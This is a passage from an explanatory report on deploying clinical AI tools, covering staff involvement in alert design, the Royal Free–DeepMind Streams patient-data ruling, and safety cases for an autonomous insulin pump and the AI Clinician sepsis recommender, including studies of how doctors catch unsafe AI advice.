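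A direct test would give every hospital the same model and randomly assign either local staff or a central team to design the alerts and the response. If local design reduced mortality from 0.55 to 0.45 percent, a trial would need roughly 150,000 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomised whole hospitals. A trial that measured how often staff respond to an alert within an hour would need far fewer patients, but a quick response would do little for patients if the treatment doesn't help.

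### When staff took part and the result still disappointed

At Næstved Hospital in Denmark, ward staff at all levels spent several years helping to develop a chart for recording vital signs and an early-warning score. *Imperfect Implementation of an Early Warning Scoring System* reports that staff still often failed to react to abnormal scores, or to check patients more frequently when they should have. Interviews showed that many had reasoned correctly about the score, and some had acted correctly without writing it down. The researchers blame poor knowledge of what an abnormal score means and what to do about it, and recommend better training.

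They also argue that the chart's design is not the problem because staff helped to develop it, but people can help to design a chart and still find it hard to use on a busy shift. The only way to find out whether this chart is hard to use is to watch staff use it.

A British tool for family doctors failed in another way. It suggests who should handle a patient's online request, how, and how urgently. *Designing for situated AI-human decision making* (Wilson, Scott and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developer learned from a small group of keen practices. These received many online requests and had teams of doctors to sort them, so the developer built a fast screen for doctors who were only sorting requests. In other practices, nurses or administrative staff sorted the requests, or few patients used the online form. Some of these practices hardly used the tool. The evaluation found signs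 that it could save time but no evidence that it made decisions more accurate.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that developers should involve users again at each new site. The advice is reasonable, since the practices differed in ways the developer had not expected. But if people credit user involvement for every success and blame every failure on too little of it, no result can count against it. Anyone who claims that involvement works should say beforehand how much is enough and what result would change their mind.

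### Objections to involving staff

The most common worry is that consultation is only for show. A hospital may choose a product, invite nurses to a meeting and describe the result as designed with staff. One defence is to record which decisions changed because of what people said. St Michael's could list several, including the 48-hour prediction period and the cap on repeat alerts. Patient advisers also asked who should tell patients about a prediction, and the hospital gave this task to the patients' doctors. But a change that staff asked for isn't always an improvement. The cap spares staff annoyance, but a patient who has already triggered five alerts may be one of the least stable on the ward. The hospital would also have to record what happened to such patients afterwards.

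Staff time is a more serious problem for small hospitals. Nine people meeting for an hour every week spend about 470 hours a year, and some of this time comes out of patient care. A hospital that adopts a finished tool may need to ask staff only about what differs locally, such as who carries the phone at night. If staff are left out entirely, they may hardly use the tool, as happened with the new software in the British practices. Nobody has shown in these cases that the hours spent on meetings did more for patients than the same hours on the ward would have.

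Senior staff can also dominate discussions about a tool. St Michael's asked respected senior doctors and nursing leaders to promote CHARTwatch, which probably helped staff accept it but may also have made it harder for a junior nurse to say that the alerts were useless. Interviewing staff separately can help, as can tracking which alerts they ignore, since this shows what people do even if nobody dares to complain. CONCERN goes further, because a nurse's worry affects the score whether or not she speaks up. But the score doesn't show a doctor why she is worried, and she can't use it to object to the tool itself.

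Finally, staff may agree on something that is bad for patients. The Toronto clinicians wanted few false alarms, which meant missing more patients at risk. Of the patients who later died or went to intensive care, 44 percent never reached the high-risk level that triggers an alert, though most of them were rated medium risk. A model based on nurses' habits could also repeat their oversights. If nurses check some patients less often because they don't share a language, the model will underestimate those patients' risk.

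Lee and colleagues looked for such unfairness in the CONCERN trial. Clinicians opened the detailed prediction screen about equally often for all groups, and the reduction in deaths was larger for patients whose main language was not English, with a hazard ratio of 0.419. In those hospitals, at least, the tool does not seem to have disadvantaged these patients. Nurses and doctors could not have established this in a meeting, however well they represented the ward, because it required comparing deaths between groups of patients.

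## The Streams kidney alert in London: patient data used for safety testing

Researchers could compare deaths between groups in the CONCERN trial only because they had access to patients' records. Hospitals also need such records for silent trials and local validation, but the law limits who may see them and for what purpose. In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a public body that runs three hospitals in north London, gave identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company owned by Google. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that warns doctors of kidney injury. Two years later, Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law in its use of the records for testing. The ruling did not concern the app's quality.

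### The alert and the national rule behind it

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, affects up to 20 percent of acute hospital admissions in the United Kingdom, according to *Service evaluation of the implementation of a digitally-enabled care pathway* (2017). Doctors look for a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. They need earlier results for comparison, because a single high value may reflect kidneys that have worked poorly for years. If two men both have a creatinine of 160, but one had 80 last spring and the other has had 160 all year, probably only the first has suffered a recent injury.

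In 2014 NHS England told hospitals to use an automated rule that makes this comparison. The Royal Free trust's letter *Request for information* (2016) explains that the rule uses one year of earlier creatinine results. The rule involves no artificial intelligence. Streams applied it and sent alerts to dedicated iPhones, according to *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor* (Williams, 2023), a High Court judgment with the fullest account of the project. Clinicians could then use the phone to open the patient's test results and history, which they previously had to collect from several hospital systems.

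Even a simple rule needs testing in a new app, because the app might attach a result to the wrong patient or fail to find last year's blood test. DeepMind also told a research ethics committee in October 2015 that the rule itself could miss cases, misjudge their severity and raise false alerts. A test could therefore show that Streams had applied the rule correctly even when the rule gave the wrong result for a patient.

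### From the first agreement to live use

The trust and DeepMind began working together in July 2015, according to BloombergQuint's *DeepMind's Access to U.K. Health Data Deemed 'Inappropriate'* (2017). The trust had been sending data to University College London (UCL) for a similar project, which UCL had just ended. On 29 September the trust signed an information sharing agreement with Google that covered both kidney alerts and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems".

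In October the trust redirected the live data feed from UCL to DeepMind and sent up to four years of older records. These could include names, addresses, test results and doctors' notes. The trust did not ask or tell the patients, and gave them no chance to opt out.

DeepMind designed and built Streams between July and November using invented data. It then tested the app on thousands of invented patients and, with hospital staff, on a feed of invented records. In several rounds of tests from December 2015 to December 2016, clinicians compared the app's alerts with their own recognition of kidney injury in real patients.

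Cían Hughes, a doctor who helped develop Streams, told the court that these comparisons involved about 200 to 300 patients. The system held all the transferred records, but he said staff accessed only those patients' records during the tests. The regulator had treated the processing of all 1.6 million records as part of the testing, and Williams did not resolve the disagreement.

The on-site tests revealed problems with the hospital's data that the earlier tests had missed. DeepMind recreated these problems with new fictitious cases, fixed them and repeated the tests. Fictitious data had therefore not been enough to make the app ready for patients.

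In April 2016 the magazine New Scientist questioned whether patients had properly consented. The trust and DeepMind signed a more detailed agreement that November, and Streams went live in February 2017.

A privacy impact assessment is a written analysis of a project's risks to people's data. *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, reports that the trust carried one out only after DeepMind had the records. In September 2015, someone could have asked why a test on a few hundred patients needed 1.6 million records. The answer might have led to a smaller transfer, or at least a notice to patients. Once DeepMind had the data, the trust could only restrict their use or have them deleted.

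### Why the regulators objected

The trust relied on implied consent for direct care. For example, when a family doctor refers a patient to a specialist, the patient expects the specialist to see the relevant records, so nobody has to ask separately for permission to share them. The trust argued that implied consent also covered Streams because doctors would use the app to treat patients.

Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, advised the government on the confidentiality of patient data. In *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016), she told the trust that developing new technology is not direct care, even if doctors will later use it to care for patients. Implied consent also has to match what patients reasonably expect, and she did not believe it did here.

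Powis (2016), the trust's medical director, replied that the hospital had used patient data only to test the app, not to develop it. That fits the evidence that DeepMind built the app with invented data. But in July he had written that the tests focused on "refining the design and functionality of the application", which sounds like development. Hughes later told the court that the tests had not served this purpose. Even if the July letter described the tests wrongly, it had weakened the trust's legal argument.

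The National Data Guardian's *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016), a letter to the ICO, lists further problems. The contract did not clearly limit DeepMind to following the trust's instructions. It also did not mention blood tests ordered by family doctors, although DeepMind received the results and the family doctors were legally responsible for those results. Caldicott's advisers thought an impact assessment at the start would have helped the trust identify and reduce many of these problems.

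In July 2017, the ICO announced that the trust had not complied with the Data Protection Act (*Royal Free*, 2017). It found that the trust had breached four of the Act's eight principles: fair and lawful processing, data that are not excessive, respect for people's rights, and security. The ICO was not persuaded that testing the app required 1.6 million records. It asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, complete an impact assessment and commission an independent audit.

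The regulator did not fine the trust or stop it from using Streams. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* explains that a fine would have required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and says it is doubtful that this breach qualified.

The ruling was against the trust because the trust was the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. DeepMind was a processor, which has to follow the controller's instructions. Even so, in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) admitted that DeepMind had underestimated the rules on patient data. They wrote that it had been "almost exclusively focused on building tools that nurses and doctors wanted". DeepMind had involved staff early, as many people recommend, but it could not infer patients' expectations from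 the staff's needs or approval.

### Realistic tests and lawful tests

The trust replied that no responsible hospital would use a system without thorough testing, and that the NHS's clinical safety rules required a test on live data before the hospital could approve the app for patient care. Caldicott accepted that safety testing was important. The dispute was about which legal basis allowed the testing and how much data it needed.

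Hogan Lovells' *Focus on Google DeepMind under the GDPR's lens* points out that the regulator did not rule out using personal data for tests. English law also has a procedure, under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, for sharing confidential medical information without consent in specific circumstances. The trust did not use it. We don't know whether an application would have succeeded, but applying would have required the trust to justify the transfer before making it.

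Safety testing does not fit easily into either direct care or research. *Request for information* (Caldicott, 2016) includes an email from Julian Huppert, one of DeepMind's unpaid independent reviewers. His panel had found the definition of direct care unclear and suggested a third category for projects like Streams, with stricter requirements such as access logs and notices to patients. This seems reasonable, because a safety test may not help the patient whose record it uses, but it is closer to that patient's care than most research is.

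The amount of data is harder to judge. The trust argued that doctors needed old results to see, for example, that a patient had already had several kidney injuries or a transplant. This is a good reason to show doctors the history once the app is in use, but a weaker reason to transfer everyone's records before the first test. However, the hospital could not choose the 300 test patients in advance because it did not know who would arrive with failing kidneys.

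One compromise would have been to load a patient's history only on admission. This would have exposed fewer people's data but added a step that could fail and delay an alert. The trust could also have sent fewer years of data. In 2016–17 it asked DeepMind to delete everything from before about November 2014, which was most of the period the original transfer covered.

The ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) accepted that clinical testing had required large volumes of data to keep patients safe. The regulator had not been persuaded of this two years earlier, but the trust had since shown that it had considered whether the processing was necessary and proportionate. The trust might have persuaded the regulator sooner if it had set out its reasons before the transfer.

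### The audit and the court claims

The trust hired the law firm Linklaters for the audit. In *Digital health and medical confidentiality* (2018), the firm summarised its conclusion that the trust's use of Streams was lawful but could improve in some areas. The audit treated the testing as part of direct care. On confidentiality, it focused on whether a clinician's conscience would be troubled rather than what patients would expect.

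Caldicott disagreed, and the ICO called this approach inconsistent with accepted thinking. But the duty of confidence comes from court decisions and was outside the ICO's powers. The ICO could therefore say it was satisfied with the trust's current data processing without settling how a hospital could meet the duty of confidence during a test.

The courts did not answer this question either. Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million people. The High Court rejected the claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024).

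In this type of claim, every member of the group needed a realistic chance of winning. Some records might contain only trivial details of a short hospital visit that the patient had already made public. Such a patient would have no realistic chance, so the claim failed for everyone, including people with much more sensitive records. Sharp and colleagues stressed that they were not ruling on whether individual patients had valid claims. Google and DeepMind won the case, but the court did not declare the transfer lawful.

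### Did Streams help patients?

The alert could have been clinically useful even though the trust tested it unlawfully. UCL led the evaluation, which appeared in two journals in 2019. The Royal Free reported that Streams sped up detection and prevented missed cases. According to Med-Tech News, clinicians could respond to urgent cases within 14 minutes, whereas detection had previously taken hours. Digital Health's *DeepMind's Streams app saves £2,000 per patient, peer review finds* (2019) reports that the average cost of an admission with acute kidney injury fell by 17 percent, or £2,123.

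These results suggest that care became faster and cheaper, but they do not show that more patients recovered or survived. Average costs can also fall because a hospital identifies more mild cases, although that may not be the reason here. UCL was also not a complete outsider, since it had run the earlier project and approached DeepMind together with the trust.

The evaluation tested Streams together with a care pathway that the hospital had built around it. The hospital added the pathway because it was uncertain whether alerts alone improve care, as the researchers had written in 2017. The UK Kidney Association cites evidence that combining kidney alerts, standard treatment steps and staff education can improve detection and shorten hospital stays, but does not reduce deaths. The Streams results are compatible with this evidence.

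Hughes emphasised that the app had produced about 52,000 kidney alerts. That is roughly 50 a day from February 2017 to November 2019, when the trust stopped using Streams for these alerts. The total reflects how heavily the hospital relied on the app, but does not measure how many patients benefited. The trust stopped using Streams altogether by the end of January 2023. Williams gives no reason, so the decision is not evidence that the app had failed.

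### What a privacy officer decides

A privacy officer in such a project has to help settle six issues, each of which can affect how well the hospital can test the tool. The table's last column is partly inferred from the Streams case and also applies to other tools.

| Decision | What happened with Streams | What a restrictive choice can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: what may the project use the data for? | The first agreement covered kidney alerts and much broader decision support | The hospital needs new approval to test the tool for another condition |
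| Legal basis: what entitles the hospital to use them? | The trust relied on implied consent | If every patient must agree first, unconscious and very ill patients may be missing from the test |
| Minimum data: whose records, and which parts? | DeepMind received up to four years of records, but at first no list of dialysis patients | The tool misses cases or raises false alerts because it lacks information |
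| Access: who may open a record? | A few DeepMind staff could do so for maintenance | The vendor cannot investigate a fault |
| Retention: when must someone delete the data? | By late 2019, only data from 2018 onwards remained | Staff cannot re-examine old alerts or compare performance over several years |
| Vendor terms: what may the company do? | The trust and DeepMind replaced the first contract in 2016 | The vendor cannot use local errors to improve the tool |

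The dialysis list shows that less data is not always safer. Patients on dialysis already have failing kidneys, so changes in their creatinine can trigger pointless alerts. The original agreement did not include the list, but the trust later supplied it to avoid these alerts. A kidney doctor is more likely than a privacy officer to foresee this problem, but less likely to ask whether DeepMind also needs the patients' addresses.

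Fairness audits can also conflict with data minimisation. The kidney rule compares creatinine results, so a privacy officer might reasonably remove patients' ethnic origin from the data feed. But the hospital then can't use the feed to check whether the alert misses more cases in one ethnic group than in another. The hospital could keep patients' ethnic origin in its own systems and combine it with the alerts only for an audit. This protects patients better than sending the information to the vendor, but the hospital has to plan for it before deleting records.

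Access to patient records can be useful even when it is limited. When a clinician reported a fault, such as a blood test under the wrong patient's name, an authorised DeepMind employee could look at the data and correct the error. Hughes recalled that this happened less than once a month on average. Before each update, an employee also compared the old and new versions using data from about 10 to 15 patients. A ban on all outside access would have protected these patients' privacy but might have left the wrong blood test in the app. But 10 to 15 patients are too few to detect a rare error, so the hospital would also need to monitor the alerts after each update.

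Hospitals can make a similar compromise on retention by deleting most of a patient's history but keeping a record of each alert, the blood results behind it and what happened next. That may be enough to investigate a missed case a year later, but not to test a new model that uses other parts of the history.

### European and American rules

In May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the British law that applied in this case and made a data protection impact assessment a legal duty for high-risk processing. The assessment describes the planned use of data, examines whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to people and how to reduce them. The hospital must complete it before the processing starts.

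In the United States, the main law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It lets hospitals use records without individual consent for treatment and for their own operations, including assessing the quality of care. Local validation may therefore be easier to justify there, although research is subject to further rules. Sigle and Reding note in *AI in health care* that HIPAA's privacy rule predates the use of machine learning in clinical decisions and does not fully cover training algorithms on patients' data. They consider the European law more comprehensive because it requires an explicit legal basis and limits data to what is needed. In Europe, laws specifically about AI add further duties.

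Sigle and Reding want hospitals to involve privacy lawyers and compliance officers early, and to specify data rights and accountability in their contracts with vendors. This is sensible advice, and the Royal Free case supports it, but their article is an opinion piece and does not study what hospitals do. The CAIDX interviews, published in 2026, are better evidence of current practice, and they showed that hospitals interpret the same European law differently. Involving privacy staff early would not remove these differences, but it would reveal them before a hospital had spent months on a tool it could not use.

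Privacy officers also need to know what worries patients, but public discussion is an unreliable guide. Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, analysed 6,514 posts about such concerns from medical forums on Reddit. About 32 percent were about human oversight and 29 percent about safety, while no more than 0.5 percent were about sharing data with other companies. People who post on Reddit may not resemble a hospital's patients. Patients also can't complain about a data transfer they don't know about, and the Royal Free's patients didn't know about theirs in October 2015.

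## Two intensive-care systems: arguing for safety before use

The Royal Free trust had to defend its tests of Streams after running them. A safety case sets out the reasons for thinking a system is safe, and does so before use, while people can still object and make changes. Two intensive-care systems show what such an argument needs, because researchers examined their safety before any patient depended on them. One is an infusion pump that adjusts a patient's insulin automatically. The other, the AI Clinician, recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis.

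### How to build a safety case

A safety case begins with a claim that someone could show to be false. "The pump is safe" is too vague to test, so a good claim names the harm and the conditions under which the pump will prevent it. The team then describes the setting, including the ward, its staff and the other equipment. It lists the hazards and, for each one, the controls that prevent it or limit the harm. Every control needs evidence that it works in that setting. Finally, the team records its remaining doubts, so that whoever approves the tool knows the risks they are accepting.

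In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) explain that a safety case should show that the people responsible have taken all reasonable steps to reduce the risk, though some risk will remain. After an accident, a court may use the same document to check who had which duty and whether they fulfilled it.

The University of York has published guidance on building safety cases for autonomous systems in complex environments. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* explains that it covers the environment as well as the system, because a medical tool becomes part of a pathway with many staff and care options.

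Suppose a man in intensive care gets insulin from a self-adjusting pump and liquid food through a tube. The food raises his blood sugar and the insulin lowers it. He vomits, and his nurse stops the food. If the pump keeps giving insulin at the old rate, his blood sugar may fall low enough to damage his brain. A safety case for this hazard might look like this.

| Part | In this example | Who has to supply it |
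|---|---|---|
| Claim | After feeding stops, the pump or a nurse cuts the insulin before blood sugar falls below 4 millimoles per litre | Physicians set the limit, and the manufacturer designs for it |
| Setting | One nurse for each patient, day and night, and one model of feeding pump | Managers confirm the staffing, and nurses say what happens during breaks |
| Hazard | Insulin continues at the old rate after feeding stops | Nurses and physicians describe how and when feeding stops |
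| Controls | A signal from the feeding pump, a maximum insulin rate, an alarm and a stop button | The manufacturer builds them, and IT staff connect the two pumps |
| Evidence | Laboratory tests, a silent trial and timed alarm drills at night | IT staff and nurses run the tests, and the privacy officer arranges lawful use of the data |
| Remaining doubt | A nurse may disconnect the tube but leave the feeding pump running | Physicians and managers decide whether to accept the risk, after hearing from patients |

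A nurse might raise a doubt like the one in the last row at the first meeting. If she disconnects the tube to wash the patient, the feeding pump keeps running and never sends the signal. The team could add a control that does not depend on the pump, such as an alarm when blood sugar falls quickly.

Two controls may not be much safer than one if a single fault can disable both. Suppose the signal fails in one of every 100 interrupted feeds, and the nurse misses the alarm in one of 20. If these failures are independent, both happen once in 2,000 interruptions. But if the signal and the alarm use the same network, a network fault can disable both, so the risk is higher even if each control passed its own test.

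### A pump that sets its own dose

Sujan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, asked people what they would want to know about such a pump. The study, part of a programme run by the University of York and Lloyd's Register Foundation, focused on one English hospital with a 16-bed intensive care unit, where patients can receive 6 to 12 infusions at once. Errors are a serious concern because staff are about five times as likely to make one when giving a drug into a vein as when giving it another way.

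The researchers described three ways of giving insulin to a 68-year-old man with diabetes and sepsis. At present, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand, programs the pump and starts it. The nurse then reviews his blood sugar regularly and adjusts the rate. An automated pump would check barcodes, program itself and start without a final human confirmation. An autonomous pump would also choose a protocol, measure his blood sugar continuously and change the insulin rate within preset limits.

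Between May and November 2019, the researchers interviewed four former patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four people who worked on regulation or standards. Several participants expected the pump to free up staff time, but some who worked directly with patients doubted it. One nurse said, "I don't spend ten minutes just looking at my pumps". She checked them while assessing the patient, so automation might save her only seconds. During those checks she also talked to the patient and noticed how he looked.

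Her objection matters for the safety case because adjusting the pump brings a nurse to the bed. If the pump no longer needs adjusting by hand, the hospital may lose a control it never listed because nobody thought of it as one. Other researchers had used functional resonance analysis, which examines how everyday work varies, to study infusions in intensive care. Sujan and colleagues recommend such methods so that designers do not remove the flexibility staff need to cope with problems.

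Staff also questioned whether the pump would have enough information. One pointed out that steroids and adrenaline affect blood sugar, that staff may start or stop feeding, and that some drugs come dissolved in sugar solution. The same person asked when the pump should alert staff, and whether it would raise the insulin rate again or sound an alarm if it had reached its highest planned rate and the patient's blood sugar was still 25 after 15 minutes. An alarm would add to the more than 1,000 that intensive-care staff can already hear in a shift.

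A nurse who takes over from a failing pump must also remember how to do the task manually. Staff had seen colleagues lose skills after earlier systems arrived, and they wanted to keep practising dose calculations. A safety case that relies on manual control should therefore include evidence, perhaps from regular drills, that nurses still have the skills to take over.

### What counts as evidence, and who takes the blame

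The groups agreed that existing practice for medical devices was a good starting point for evidence, including independent review, a clear intended use and a safety argument. One participant estimated that about 80 percent of what developers already do for medical devices would also apply to AI, and that the other 20 percent would need new standards.

They still emphasised different things. One developer thought the evidence for AI should be the same as for any other system. A regulator wanted to know how the developer had cleaned the training data, what biases remained, and what happens after a false positive or a false negative. Clinical staff worried most about drug interactions and patients with several illnesses. These demands are compatible, but evidence that satisfies the developer could leave out the cases that worry clinical staff.

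Software that keeps learning was harder to fit into existing practice. A developer complained that regulators like a system that stays the same after certification, and called for a culture change. Regulators accepted that approval before sale and monitoring afterwards would not be enough. Some suggested letting the software learn in batches, with strict version control. Developers suggested agreeing in advance on a range of minor changes that would not need new approval.

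Participants liked that the pump would record everything it did, because investigators would depend less on memory. But a hospital employee and a developer expected that the clinician would be held responsible anyway. A nurse imagined a patient dying because a pump had stopped giving a blood-pressure drug, and asked, "Is it good enough to say well the pump didn't tell me?" Participants also feared that manufacturers might delay an investigation to protect their reputation, and one developer said that the value of training data could make it difficult to share.

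All four patients valued the company of nurses, which none of the technical evidence covers, and one expected to feel lost with machines alone. Another thought many people would accept whatever the NHS approved. This trust makes the hospital's own checks more important, since most patients will assume that somebody has done them.

The interviews were about an imagined pump at one hospital, took place before the pandemic, and included only four patients, too few to represent intensive-care patients generally. They are therefore more useful for identifying hazards than for measuring opinion. One of the four researchers worked for NHS Digital, which managed England's safety standards for health software, so the finding that existing standards are a good start deserves some caution.

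### How the AI Clinician learned

Doctors treat low blood pressure caused by sepsis with fluids, and then with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too little of either can deprive the organs of blood, and too much can also do harm. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40 percent of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and experts still disagree about how to balance fluids and vasopressors.

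Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician to learn this balance from past treatment. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes the data, which came from 17,083 patients with sepsis in Boston intensive care units between 2001 and 2012. The software split each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states, or groups with similar patient measurements. For each state, it chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

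It chose by reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for the actions that bring the most reward over time. The AI Clinician earned a positive reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a negative one if not. In simplified form, the calculation is:

value of a dose = reward or penalty now + expected value of the best dose in the next state

Most doses bring no immediate reward, so their value depends on the patient states that follow. If patients in one state tended to move to a better state after a small vasopressor dose, and patients in that better state tended to survive, the small dose gets a high value. The method never tries a treatment on anyone. Its estimates can be wrong because doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients, so a drug may look harmful if the records do not fully show how ill those patients were.

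### Four hazards and a penalty

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, asked how often the AI Clinician recommended something plainly dangerous. They followed a York method called AMLAS, which links the hazards of a whole system to specific requirements for its machine-learning part. Over several rounds, expert clinicians helped them define four hazards, which covered giving too much or too little of each treatment. They then searched for these hazards in 984,269 recorded decision points. Blood pressure in the table is the average over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury.

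| Hazardous decision | When it counts as hazardous | Decision points at risk | Share where clinicians did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | Blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Blood pressure of 55 or less, with low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid dose | Blood pressure of 75 or more, high pressure in the central veins and over 10 litres of fluid already accumulated | 9,409 | 37% |

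Clinicians made one of these decisions at 21,489 points, or 2.2 percent of the total. The original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079 points. The researchers then retrained it with a penalty of 30 for every hazardous decision, a value they chose by trial and error. In the formula above, the penalty immediately lowers the value of a hazardous dose, even if the patients who received it tended to survive.

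The retrained version recommended a hazardous decision at 18,929 points, which Festor and colleagues describe as 12 percent fewer than the clinicians. It was about 6 percent fewer than the original AI Clinician, a comparison that better measures the effect of the penalty. The team also estimated how well each version would perform under its own reward system. These scores, which are calculated from old records and are not survival rates, fell from 99.5 for the original to 90 for the retrained version, while clinicians scored 0. The team considers the loss small and partly expected, since the new version's score includes penalties.

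A penalty discourages a hazardous dose without forbidding it, as the remaining 18,929 cases show. Software could block all four decisions, because it can recognise them from recorded values. But it would then also block justified exceptions, such as for some patients with bleeding around the brain who need unusually high blood pressure. A hospital might prefer to have doctors confirm such a dose after a warning, as long as warnings are rare enough that doctors still read them.

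The comparison with clinicians also probably overcounts human mistakes, by an unknown amount, which makes the software look better than it should. Some doctors may have deliberately left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well or who were dying. The team tried to exclude dying patients but expected that some remained. Other doctors may have had reasons that the records do not contain.

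The study still does what a good safety case should by naming the hazards, stating a requirement for each, measuring the effect of a change and listing the uncertainties, including the lack of an agreed limit for low blood pressure. Its evidence comes only from the records the model trained on. The researchers did not test whether avoiding these decisions would have helped patients, or how the system would perform in a working unit. They also left out known hazards, such as giving large amounts of fluid to someone with heart failure, and they call the approach necessary but not sufficient.

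### Do doctors stop unsafe advice?

The AI Clinician only makes recommendations, so a doctor could reject an unsafe one that the penalty did not prevent. In a safety case, the doctor's judgement needs supporting evidence, like any other control.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this control with 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward. The ward had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctor prescribed fluids and a vasopressor for the next hour, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change the prescription. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. One of the unsafe recommendations was to sharply raise the vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure and leaking heart valves.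 The researchers had invented all the advice, so the results show how doctors react to bad advice but not how often the AI Clinician gives it.

The researchers asked doctors whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations (95 percent confidence interval 75 to 91) and 29 percent of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92 percent for unsafe advice, but this includes doctors who asked for a second opinion instead of stopping it. A senior colleague would probably have rejected most of that advice. However, doctors had wanted a second opinion in 40 percent of cases before they saw any advice, so the unsafe recommendation did not prompt all of these requests.

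As a test for unsafe advice, the doctors had a sensitivity of 83 percent and a specificity of 71 percent. A third of the recommendations used to measure these rates were unsafe, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If only 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors with the same rates would stop about eight of those and about 287 of the 990 safe ones, so nearly all their interventions would be against safe advice. This need not harm patients, since the doctor's own dose may be just as good, but it would remove much of the tool's intended benefit.

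Doctors on a real ward may also be less watchful than those in the simulation, who had no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the tool on current patients. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues say could make doctors look better at spotting bad advice than they are. In the Kenyan clinics described earlier, more than half of the harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes. Those clinicians had less training and used a different tool, but they were treating real patients during their normal work.

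In the Boston records, clinicians had left very low blood pressure untreated in more than half of the cases that the safety study counted as hazardous. Doctors with the same habits are unlikely to object when software recommends leaving it untreated. Human oversight is therefore weakest against errors that the software learned from humans. The simulation used obviously wrong doses, so it did not test for these errors.

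Colleagues can weaken the check too. After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, accepted advice they had wanted to stop. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a ward, where the nurse might be the one who spots the mistake.

Explanations are a popular remedy for automation bias, since a doctor who sees the reasons for a recommendation might notice that they are bad. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 of the same 38 doctors wore glasses that recorded where they looked. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe. They did not clearly look more often at the four explanations shown with the advice, though the sample was too small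 to rule out a difference. The doctors rated the explanations as useful, but their ratings did not match how much they had looked at them. A safety case should therefore not count an explanation as a control just because staff say it is useful.

A larger experiment gives some grounds for optimism. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first checked a sepsis system on 6,928 past patients. Its recommendations were better than the original treatment overall but significantly worse in complex cases than in others. The researchers then gave 228 American critical-care doctors six complex cases with the system's advice. Doctors who saw a plain recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3 percent of decisions, compared with the 31.8 percent they would have reached by always following it. Doctors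 who saw a less prescriptive form of advice chose the best treatment in 42.9 percent.

Sivaraman and colleagues think that weak advice made doctors reconsider their first assessment. If so, a tool can help even when it is wrong, and how often doctors agree with it is an even poorer measure of its value. But it is a low standard to require only that doctors do better than they would by blindly following the tool. Before buying it, a hospital would also want to know how the same doctors do without any advice.

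### Counting on oversight in a safety case

A rough calculation shows how much risk might remain despite doctors' oversight. Suppose a unit always has four patients with sepsis and receives a recommendation for each of them every four hours, or 8,760 a year. If 1.9 percent are hazardous, as with the retrained AI Clinician, and doctors stop 83 percent of those, about 28 a year still get through. Some of these would be harmless exceptions, but doctors might also stop fewer than 83 percent, for the reasons above. The calculation is too crude to predict harm, but it shows why the argument for safety cannot rest only on a doctor making the final decision.

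In the simulation, junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70 percent of cases and senior doctors in 28 percent. If the safety case counts these requests as a control, a senior doctor must be available to answer them at night. Managers have to show this with the rota and a record of how long such requests take at night. If no senior doctor is available then, the hospital could limit the tool to daytime use.

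### England's paired standards

England has two standards for managing the clinical risks of health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts the software into use. The manufacturer and the organisation must each keep a hazard log and write a safety case report. Each also needs a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management who oversees this work and approves the report.

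The two standards sensibly divide the safety argument between the manufacturer and the hospital. In the insulin example, the manufacturer can show that the pump reduces the rate when it receives the signal, but only the hospital can show that its feeding pumps send the signal and that a nurse hears the alarm. The hospital can use the manufacturer's report as a starting point for its own, but it still needs to examine the ward.

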